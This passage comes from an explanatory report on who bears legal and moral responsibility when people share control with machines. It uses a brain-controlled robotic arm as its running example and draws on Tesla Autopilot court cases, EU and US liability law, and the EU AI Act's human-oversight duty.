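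The Directive also does not cover ordinary carelessness by a clinic. If a clinician calibrated the decoder in a hurry, the carer would have to prove negligence under national law. *Emergent Neurotechnologies and Challenges to Responsibility Frameworks* raises the similar question of whether a claim over a brain implant should be against the surgeon who inserted the device, the neurologist who chose its settings or the company that developed it.

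The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. Recent incidents involving AI agents have revived the debate. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said a Green member arguing for new rules.

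Even the rules that the EU has adopted may work differently between member states. Member states generally can't make them stricter or looser, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that draft national laws already differed on development risk, non-material damage and disclosure. In summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed five countries, including Spain and Greece, that had made no publicly known progress toward transposing the directive.

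### Medical devices in the United States

In the United States, whether a carer can sue the manufacturer may depend on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the arm. The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. Class II devices pose low to moderate risk, while Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the company to submit clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

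That approval can protect the manufacturer from lawsuits, because federal law bars states from imposing different safety requirements on medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the Supreme Court held that this rule also blocks most state-law claims that an approved device was unsafe. Lawyers call this pre-emption. Victims can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements.

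Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies can't design a device to satisfy 50 different sets of state rules, and that lawsuits can drive useful products off the market. Billauer reports that fear of litigation led some raw material suppliers to stop selling to implant manufacturers, and that the price of silicone rose from $6 to $100 a pound by 1995. But pre-emption removes much of the deterrent effect of lawsuits and can leave injured people without compensation.

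Billauer wrote in 2021 that the FDA had put BCI-controlled devices in Class II, which meant lighter review but left more room for lawsuits. Billauer would move devices that act on thought alone to Class III, but keep manufacturers liable if they fail to test for obvious dangers, such as a half-formed thought triggering the device or an emergency stop working too slowly. A company that knew about such a danger and chose not to test for it might even be reckless.

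This combination makes sense because, as Billauer points out, regulators tend to concentrate on the danger to the user and may overlook bystanders. The man can weigh the risk of burns against the benefit of making his own tea, but his carer has not agreed to take that risk. European law protects the carer better because, under the new Directive, official approval does not by itself excuse the manufacturer, which would have to prove that following a legal requirement caused the defect.

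### The nearest court decisions

Lawyers who write about BCIs have mostly argued from invented cases, such as Billauer's aunt and Kiel-Chisholm's driver. The closest real decisions concern other medical devices, in which the patient's intentions play little or no part.

*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) concerned a surgical robot, a machine that needs a skilled operator. A patient had suffered serious complications after an operation with the robot. The Supreme Court of Washington State held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it, and that warning the surgeon was not enough. By analogy, the manufacturer of a robotic arm might have to warn the clinic that supplies it as well as the man who uses it. It is less clear whether the manufacturer should also warn his carer, who neither bought nor operates the arm.

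The most useful European precedent is *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik v AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015), which Mondaq's *Defective by Design* summarises. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if a group of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators has a significantly higher than normal failure rate, a court may treat every device in the group as defective, without proof that a patient's own implant was faulty. A carer who couldn't reconstruct what the copilot did during one reach might similarly rely on the accident record of all arms of the same model.

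That would help only if the court knew what failure rate was normal. A pacemaker is supposed to work every time, but every decoder sometimes misreads its user. An error rate tolerable for moving blocks could be far too high for carrying boiling water. Bublitz and colleagues urge researchers, engineers and doctors to develop standards for permissible uses and risks, which courts could consult. A standard for a kitchen arm might specify how often it may grip the wrong object and still be sold for use around hot drinks.

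## What have courts decided about drivers who share control with a car?

Driving is the main field in which courts have had to divide fault between a person and a machine acting together. Millions of cars can steer and adjust their speed while a driver supervises, and some have killed people while doing so. Judges and juries have had to decide how far drivers are responsible for actions they only partly controlled. A court would face a similar question about the man in the kettle case.

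Most of these cases involve Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

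Autopilot would have limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator. A light press overrode that limit and left the automatic steering on, so McGee and the car each controlled part of the driving. The table shows what each was doing, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

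| Task | Who was doing it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The car | Autopilot steered until it shut off about 1.65 seconds before the impact |
| Speed | McGee | He held the car at about 62 mph with the accelerator |
| Braking | Nobody | An alert had appeared a minute earlier that cruise control would not brake, and the separate emergency braking never engaged |
| Watching the road | McGee was supposed to | He was looking for his phone; the car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but sounded no alarm |

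McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, but he testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

Tesla's records showed that the driver had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. He frequently responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla had this information but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

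### How the jury divided the fault

McGee settled with the victims separately. In their case against Tesla, the victims argued that Autopilot's design was defective because it lacked three features: one that would have blocked Autopilot in the area where McGee crashed, one that would have used a camera to check that he was watching the road, and one that would have braked for hazards outside the car's lane (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

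Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to rule that McGee alone had caused the crash. Under Florida law, an injury can have several legal causes if each is substantial, and the victims had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. Tesla stated in the owner's manual that the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but let drivers turn it on elsewhere.

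Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn McGee, since everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom held that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that this danger might not be obvious. In Tesla's own surveys, a significant number of consumers thought the name Autopilot meant the car could drive itself.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found that McGee's negligence and a defect in the car had both caused the harm. It put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

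The jury had no formula for setting these percentages. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, McGee and Tesla would each score 1 if the crash needed both his inattention and the defect. The jury also had to compare a driver's carelessness with a flaw in a product, which are different kinds of thing. Still, giving each a substantial share makes sense given what each could have done and when. McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds, but Tesla had had three months to respond to his strikeouts.

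In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car could have prevented the 2019 crash, because McGee's foot was on the accelerator. This answers the complaint about braking well. It is less convincing about where drivers could use Autopilot, because the car already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, which suggests that its software could tell highways from other roads.

Tesla's argument about causation is harder to answer. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The jury therefore had to estimate how attentive he would have been without Autopilot, which no log could have recorded.

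### How 33% became $243 million

The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla had to pay only its 33% share of this $129 million, or about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Under the new EU Directive, the victims could claim their whole loss from Tesla if they proved the defect. In Florida, they could recover only a third from Tesla and had to seek the rest from McGee.

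Punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them. To award them, the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, here meaning a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla, objects that the victims' case rested entirely on strict liability and that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. If the jury followed its instructions, it must have found either intentional misconduct or gross negligence, but without specific findings, nobody knows which acts it thought deserved punishment.

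The jury therefore judged Tesla's share of the responsibility separately from how badly it had behaved. It found Tesla responsible for a third of the harm, but considered its conduct bad enough to deserve a penalty nearly five times as large as the compensation it owed.

### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Stempel, 2026). Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial (Electrek, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

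The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Florida courts have almost eliminated such awards in cases about defective cars. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a state appeal court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, partly because Tesla had met industry standards. The Foundation adds that Tesla kept improving its warnings and that the jury assigned most of the fault to McGee. The 23 strikeouts are evidence against the claim that Tesla did enough about misuse, but it is much harder to show that its response was as bad as criminal manslaughter, the comparison Florida courts have used.

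Tesla has also asked for smaller reductions. It argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant owes, and that the US Constitution allows no more than an equal amount in this case. The table shows what Tesla would pay under each outcome, in millions of dollars before interest, if the compensation stays the same.

| Decision on appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
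|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment upheld | 42.6 | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times compensation | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages capped at the same amount | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies warn that the verdict will discourage companies from adding safety features, since Tesla would not have faced this claim if it had sold the car without Autopilot. That is a real risk if courts punish companies just for not adding every possible safeguard. But a feature that helps attentive drivers can also make others less attentive, and a company that never has to pay for that inattention has less reason to prevent it.

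### When prosecutors charge the driver

In criminal cases, prosecutors have focused on the person behind the wheel. In December 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot on left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. Riad pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

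Rafaela Vasquez did less of the driving than Riad. Uber employed her to sit in a self-driving test car and take over if something went wrong. In March 2018 the car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 and said she had been watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been checking work messages on another device. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' supervised probation.

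The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found fault with both Vasquez and Uber. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But the car's software, which detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, and it supervised its operators poorly. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company.

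Both cases ended in pleas, so neither produced a ruling on how much automation should reduce a driver's guilt. The light sentences might reflect some sympathy on this point, but judges consider many other things in sentencing.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what may happen to people like Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when a complex system fails, its human operator may similarly absorb blame that is misplaced, because the operator had only limited control. This protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, after which public attention focused on the errors of operators and pilots who had been working with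 confusing automation.

Vasquez's case fits this description fairly well. She was the only person prosecutors charged, although Uber had chosen the software, disabled the emergency braking and given one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself. But she also bore some responsibility, because watching the road was her job and, according to the NTSB, she could probably have prevented the death or at least reduced the force of the impact.

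The Benavides verdict is evidence against a simple version of Elish's idea. Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame, and he had admitted he wasn't looking, so the jury could easily have blamed him alone. Instead it assigned Tesla a third of the fault and imposed large punitive damages. McGee's 67% share doesn't show that he was a crumple zone either, because he controlled the car's speed and could have looked up at any time. A large share of the blame may be fair, so to show that someone has absorbed too much, we need to compare their share with the control they had.

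The difference between the two outcomes may owe something to the kind of case. In a civil trial, the victims' lawyers chose to pursue the manufacturer and could obtain its records, whereas in a criminal case the prosecutor decides whom to charge. It is also usually easier to prove that one driver was careless than to find someone in a large company with a guilty mind. Moral crumple zones may therefore be more common in criminal law, though two prosecutions and one verdict can't establish that. (The experiments on how onlookers judge accidents between people and automated vehicles point in different directions too.)

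### What a pressed accelerator shows

A driver can also try to blame the car. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver blamed Autopilot, but the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

In this case, the data showed who was in control and why an investigator needs more than a record of whether Autopilot was on. McGee, too, was pressing his accelerator, but by no more than 20%, which left the automatic steering engaged. Pressing the pedal can take away all of the machine's control or only part of it, depending on how far the driver pushes.

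The finding about the accelerator pedal makes it harder to claim that Autopilot accelerated into the house, but it doesn't by itself show whether the driver was reckless. A driver may floor the accelerator deliberately, mistake it for the brake, or panic because the car has done something unexpected. These drivers would deserve very different amounts of blame, although each had overridden Autopilot.

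The people who need the data may also have to get it from a company with an interest in the result. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) recounts suggestions at the Benavides trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. Tesla called the accusation of a cover-up false.

### What the settlements leave undecided

Few disputes over Autopilot reach a verdict. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes one that Tesla settled in September. In February 2023, Genesis Mendoza Martinez was driving a Model S on Autopilot at about 70 mph when it hit a fire truck parked across a California motorway. The crash killed him and seriously injured his brother Caleb, who was in the passenger seat.

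The lawsuit claimed that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had led Mendoza to trust Autopilot too much. In May 2025 the judge allowed this claim to proceed, finding that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and that Musk's public statements could support a claim. Tesla settled on confidential terms before a jury could decide whether the name and statements had misled Mendoza.

Courts have not settled how much responsibility moves from a driver to a company that exaggerates what its machine can do. The Benavides case didn't settle this because there was no evidence that McGee had seen Tesla's advertisement or heard Musk's predictions, and he said that Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car. It seems fair that some responsibility should move, because a company that persuades people they needn't pay close attention has helped to cause their inattention,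 even if the manual tells them to pay attention.

Settlements also make it risky to generalise from the verdicts. Lambert writes that Tesla lost badly the one time it failed to settle, but Tesla has also won at trial. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary* reports that the jury cleared the company in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. If companies settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win, the verdicts will make drivers look more responsible than they typically are.

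### Laws that assign responsibility in advance

Some legislatures have tried to decide who is responsible before a crash happens. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling or monitoring it. A company must answer to the regulator for how each authorised car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. That immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so within the time allowed. They keep other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

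An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim before the companies settle any dispute about the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

These rules would not have helped McGee, because Autopilot needed constant supervision. His car could not have qualified as self-driving, and he would have kept all the duties of an ordinary driver. But the 2024 Act does make it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can safely drive itself without monitoring. The offence addresses part of what the Mendoza settlement left unresolved, but it does so through criminal law and does not reduce the driver's responsibility.

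German law keeps more responsibility with people. Since 2017, a person who turns on a highly automated driving function has counted as the driver, even while the car steers. They may turn their attention away from the road but must remain alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals them to or when it is obvious that they should. The car's keeper, usually its owner, must compensate victims up to a fixed limit even if nobody was careless. The driver is liable too, unless they can show they were not at fault.

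Germany also requires these cars to record when control passes between the driver and the system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when it malfunctions. These records would make disputes like the one in Texas easier to settle. But the duty to notice what is "obvious" could still cause arguments, since a driver who is legally allowed to look away may reasonably miss it. A 2021 law also permits driverless vehicles in approved areas, under a human "technical supervisor" who can stop them remotely.

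The British approach gives the user more certainty, and the German one gives the victim an easily identified person to claim from. Both are better suited to compensating victims than a long trial over percentages of fault. Both leave difficult cases where a person has just received a warning or has only partly taken over.

### From the car to the robotic arm

Bloom's reasoning about causes and warnings applies readily to BCIs. Even if the man in the kettle case admits that he was careless, the manufacturer may also have caused the carer's burns. It can't escape a duty to warn by saying that everyone knows boiling water is dangerous, because the relevant danger is relying on the copilot near boiling water. If the manufacturer's records showed that the arm had gripped the wrong object 23 times in three months, a jury would probably ask why the manufacturer had done nothing.

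The jury's percentages apply much less well to the man. McGee could have looked up and braked with his foot, which Autopilot did not control, but the man may have to send his stop command through the same decoder that has just misread him. McGee could also have driven without Autopilot, whereas the man can't lift a kettle without the arm. A jury that gave him 67% of the fault simply because he was the human in charge would be making him a moral crumple zone.

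If he had scalded himself, such a share of the fault could also keep him from getting any compensation from the manufacturer, even if he was badly burned and its product was partly responsible. Marquette Law School points out that, under the rule in most US states, a driver whom a jury had found 67% at fault would recover nothing if he sued Tesla.

Data would also be less decisive in the case of the robotic arm. A sensor in a car can directly measure how far the driver pressed the accelerator, but the arm's log would contain only the decoder's estimate of what the man wanted, which he could still dispute.

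Lawmakers also can't simply copy the British immunity, because it depends on a clear line between a person driving and a car driving itself. The immunity could suit an arm that uses control switching, because a log could show that the machine had full control when it gripped the kettle. It doesn't suit an arm that averages two commands with α at 0.7, since neither party is ever fully in control. Even the two sides in the Benavides case disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had turned off the emergency braking.

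The British insurance rule would be easier to adapt. An insurer could pay the carer first, then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the design was defective. This works for cars because the law requires drivers to have insurance and millions of them share the cost. Few people use BCI-controlled robotic arms, so premiums could be too high for users to pay themselves.

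## How should oversight be arranged when control is shared?

Oversight should prevent accidents or, failing that, ensure that someone can answer for them. Under the best-known standard, meaningful human control, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understands their role. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), the idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons. A soldier who presses a button whenever a prompt appears on a screen is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

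### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that its behaviour can always be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that this person must understand what the system can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

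Tracking concerns a pattern of behaviour. If the man in the kettle case wants the mug and the arm brings it, that could be luck. We also have to ask what the arm would have done if he had wanted the kettle, or if his carer had been leaning across the table. Asking users whether they felt in control won't answer this, since people can feel in control of a cursor that moves at random. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) therefore seems right to combine questionnaires with measurements of what drivers and their cars do.

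*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) sorts a driver's reasons into moral, strategic, tactical and operational ones, such as obeying the rules, getting home, overtaking and steering. The man's reasons might be, in the same order, to avoid hurting anyone, to have a drink, to go around the kettle and to move left now. The UCLA arm sometimes gripped by distance alone. On a crowded table, an arm that did this would respond to none of these reasons when it closed its hand. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that tracking also depends on what the machine can perceive. A copilot that can't tell a full kettle from an empty one can't respond to the carer's reason for wanting it kept upright.

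*Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (Tiebosch, 2024) uses the example of Mark, who has no medical training and asks an AI system to diagnose a patient, to show why tracing matters. The system does what he asked, so it tracks his intention. But the diagnosis is wrong and the treatment makes the patient worse. Mark is the only person operating the system, yet he doesn't understand it well enough to be morally responsible for the result.

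An arm can fail the tracing condition even when many people are involved. Suppose the developer knows that the arm grips anything within an inch of its hand, but has never seen the man's kitchen. The clinician has seen the kitchen, but nobody told her about the gripping rule. The man knows where the kettle stands and assumes the arm will go where he steers it. None of them knows enough to see the danger. Adding a fourth person wouldn't help, but a short warning from the developer to the clinician might.

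### Does more autonomy mean less control?

Critics object that a system can't have both high autonomy and high human control. Tiebosch attributes this objection to Schwarz (2018). People automate a task to avoid doing it themselves, so every decision the machine takes over seems to be one the person no longer controls.

Defenders of meaningful human control reply that control depends on whose reasons the system follows, and that a person need not direct each movement. Tiebosch explains this with Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale from proximal to distal reasons. Wanting to lock the door is proximal, while wanting to keep burglars out is distal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a system should follow a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. If a decoded command would swing a full kettle over the carer's lap, an arm that ignored it would be protecting the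 carer's safety, which the man cares about more.

The robot-arm experiments support this reply. One of Muelling and colleagues' users could complete the lifting task only with the machine's help, so giving up some control over the arm's movement helped him do what he intended.

But the reply requires the machine to know the man's distal reasons, and his brain signals reveal even less about those than about whether he wants the mug. An arm that acted on those reasons could also refuse to pour him a glass of wine because he wants to stay healthy. And when the copilot guesses wrongly, its action reflects nobody's reasons, so the man can prevent an accident only if he still has some direct control. The critics are therefore right only about the minority of reaches that go wrong.

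### What each safeguard costs

An arm that asks before it acts gives the man a say in every movement, but it demands the most effort. Suppose the arm picks the wrong object in 20 of 1,000 reaches, and the man answers yes or no each time. He always judges correctly, but the software misreads 4% of his answers, roughly the error rate for jaw clenches in Douglas and colleagues' kitchen study. About one wrong reach then goes ahead instead of 20, but the arm cancels 39 correct ones. With an EEG decoder that was right 59% of the time, like the one in that study, eight wrong reaches would go ahead and the arm would cancel about 400 correct ones. Even with a good signal, it makes sense for the arm to ask only before steps that are hard to undo, such as tilting the kettle.

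With a veto, the arm goes ahead unless the man objects. This saves effort, but the arm keeps moving while he objects. At 30 cm per second, a delay of half a second between his decision and the stop lets the arm travel 0.5 × 30 = 15 cm. If noticing the mistake takes him another 0.3 seconds, the arm travels 24 cm in total, more than half the distance to a kettle 40 cm away.

Engineers can shorten this distance by slowing the arm down. At 10 cm per second, it travels only 5 cm in half a second. If it slowed to that speed for the last 15 cm, a 40 cm reach would take 2.3 seconds instead of 1.3, and the extra second seems acceptable near boiling water. Stopping isn't always safe, though. An arm that stops with the kettle tipped will keep pouring, so the stop command should make it level the kettle first.

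Engineers can also limit α, the machine's share of control. If both commands are at full strength, the man can reverse the arm as long as α is below 0.5. But a noisy decoder may turn his effort into a weaker command. If he commands the arm back with strength s, between 0 and 1, while the machine pushes forward at full strength, the arm retreats only if

(1 − α) · s > α, which means α < s / (1 + s)

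For a command at half strength, α must be below one third. At that level, the machine helps less and more of the decoder's noise reaches the arm. Lowering the limit on α only near hot objects would let in more noise where it is most dangerous. A speed limit seems better there because it slows movements caused by either the machine's mistakes or the decoder's.

Some systems hand control back when they are unsure what to do. This can leave the person with the hardest part of the task and the least time to prepare. Porter and colleagues' example of an unachievable duty was having to take over a vehicle instantly. Taking over a kettle in mid-air through a noisy decoder might be just as hard, so the arm should put the kettle down before it hands over control. But the machine won't hand over control if it is confident and wrong, as in Belsare and colleagues' experiment.

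Without records, it may be impossible to trace what happened, though keeping them can't prevent an accident during the reach. A complete log also threatens the man's privacy because it contains his brain signals. The device could reduce that threat by deleting its log every week unless someone reports an accident.

### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

A veto helps only if the person notices the mistake. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. People caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about 80% when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the engines did well.

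The man with the robot arm is more like the busy participants, because steering by imagining movements already takes a lot of concentration. He may also get worse at taking over. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to handle rare, difficult failures while depriving them of the practice they need to do it well.

Improving the arm makes it harder to supervise. If the man makes 40 reaches a day and the arm errs once in 50, he sees a mistake almost every day. If it errs once in 5,000, he sees one about every four months and will probably have stopped looking for them. The better arm is still much safer. In 10,000 reaches, the worse arm makes 200 mistakes, and 40 get through even if he catches 80% of them. The better arm makes only two. Manufacturers should therefore make the arm more reliable, but they shouldn't count his attention as a safeguard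 or expect a court to blame him for missing a mistake that happens once every four months.

Relying on a machine may also change how responsible people feel. *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) borrows Cummings's term "moral buffer" for the distance people can put between themselves and an action when they rely too much on automation. They may then stop seeing the outcome as theirs to explain. Khomkhunsorn's remedy is the tracing condition, which requires people to know in advance what they will have to answer for. Clinicians could help by staging mistakes with an empty kettle during training, so that the man learns how to recognize them and what he is supposed to do.

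### The duty of human oversight in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state.

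Companies do not have to comply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices. Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues note in *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces* that the EU regulates BCIs as medical devices, so the later date applies to the robot arm.

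Some arms may be exempt from the duty for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. If the system is intended for public authorities, the company must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The delay could also weaken the carer's claim under the new product liability rules, because a court can hardly presume a defect from the breach of a safety duty that doesn't apply yet.

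AI in a product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component". The 2026 amendments exclude AI that only assists the user or adds convenience, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that the exclusion doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health and safety. A copilot that handles boiling water clearly meets that description, so a manufacturer couldn't use the exclusion to argue that Article 14 doesn't cover it. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, AI can also be high-risk because it is itself a regulated product, such as medical software. If the company sold the arm as a household machine instead, separate machinery rules would apply, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to those rules by August 2028.

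Article 14 fits a radiologist checking an AI's diagnosis much better than it fits the man with the arm. The radiologist doesn't need the AI to disagree with it, but the man's stop command may depend on the faulty decoder. Read strictly, the requirement that he be able to oversee the arm effectively should oblige the manufacturer to give him another way to stop it, such as a chin switch.

The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. At home, the man may therefore have no legal duty to supervise the arm, which seems fair, but perhaps nobody else has one either. A health service that supplied the arm could take on this role by training both him and his carer. The carer could have a stop button too, although a carer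 who is busy cooking can't watch the arm constantly.

Brain stimulators fit Article 14 even less well. The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules people wrote, so a device that compares a brain signal with two fixed thresholds may not count as AI. Patient X's self-learning stimulator would count, but she couldn't reverse its output the way a radiologist can reject a diagnosis, because the output was her own mood.

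### When the device has shaped its overseer

X's case also reveals a problem with the tracking condition. If a device makes her want excitement and then keeps her excited, it responds perfectly to what she wants. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* rules this out by arguing that the reasons a system tracks must be normative, meaning that they count in favour of an action and don't merely move the person. It also warns that a system can follow someone's immediate reasons closely while failing their deeper ones. X's immediate wish is to feel like this forever, but she also has reason not to injure a cyclist.

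On this view, oversight fails when the system produces the overseer's motives. X might check her stimulator every evening and approve of it every time, but her approval would not be independent, because the stimulator would have produced her motives for giving it. A weaker version of the problem could arise with the robot arm. If the copilot offered tea whenever the man hesitated, he might come to want tea more often, and his acceptance would then look like evidence that the copilot understood him.

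Users may also come to experience a device as part of themselves. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 article, argues that this can undermine informed consent to a brain–computer interface. Such users may find it hard to judge whether they would be better off without the device. *From trade-offs to translation* concludes that consenting once is not enough for devices that keep adapting, and that users and clinicians must be able to understand and audit what these devices do, and to intervene.

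Oversight could let other people overrule a patient whenever they dislike what she wants. A clinic that decides which of X's reasons are good could treat ordinary high spirits as a fault in the device. X could reduce this danger by agreeing to a procedure before the operation. For example, if her husband reported reckless driving, the clinic would examine her and could return the device to the last settings she had approved while well. This would still override what she wanted at the time, but on terms she had chosen before the device could influence her.

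### What UNESCO recommends

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which isn't legally binding. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, it recommends that everyone involved in a device's life, from design to disposal, be transparent about what they do and anticipate and address potential harms. It also recommends that governments strengthen their systems for reporting adverse effects, and that there be strict safeguards against the misuse of neural data.

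These duties are useful for prevention, especially the reporting systems, because clinics that supply the same arm to others could learn from an accident in one kitchen. But when everyone shares a duty, it's unclear what the developer, the clinician and the man each have to do. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) reports that the guidance calls for developers, researchers and users to be accountable for their actions. It doesn't explain how to divide that accountability when a user and a machine produced the action together.

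Feinholz, who leads UNESCO's work on bioethics, told UN News (2025) that people harmed by neurotechnology need redress and compensation. She compared them to a diner who falls ill after a meal and can complain to the restaurant's owner without knowing how to cook. The comparison works well for the carer but less well for the man, because he shared control of the action that caused the harm.

### Deciding in advance who will answer

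Before the man takes the arm home, the people involved with it could agree on who will be responsible for what. They could do this in several ways, which close different parts of the responsibility gap. The table uses the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished: in blame, in explanations between people, in explanations from public bodies, and in the motivation and ability to prevent harm.

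| Who takes responsibility | Culpability gap | Moral accountability gap | Public accountability gap | Active responsibility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
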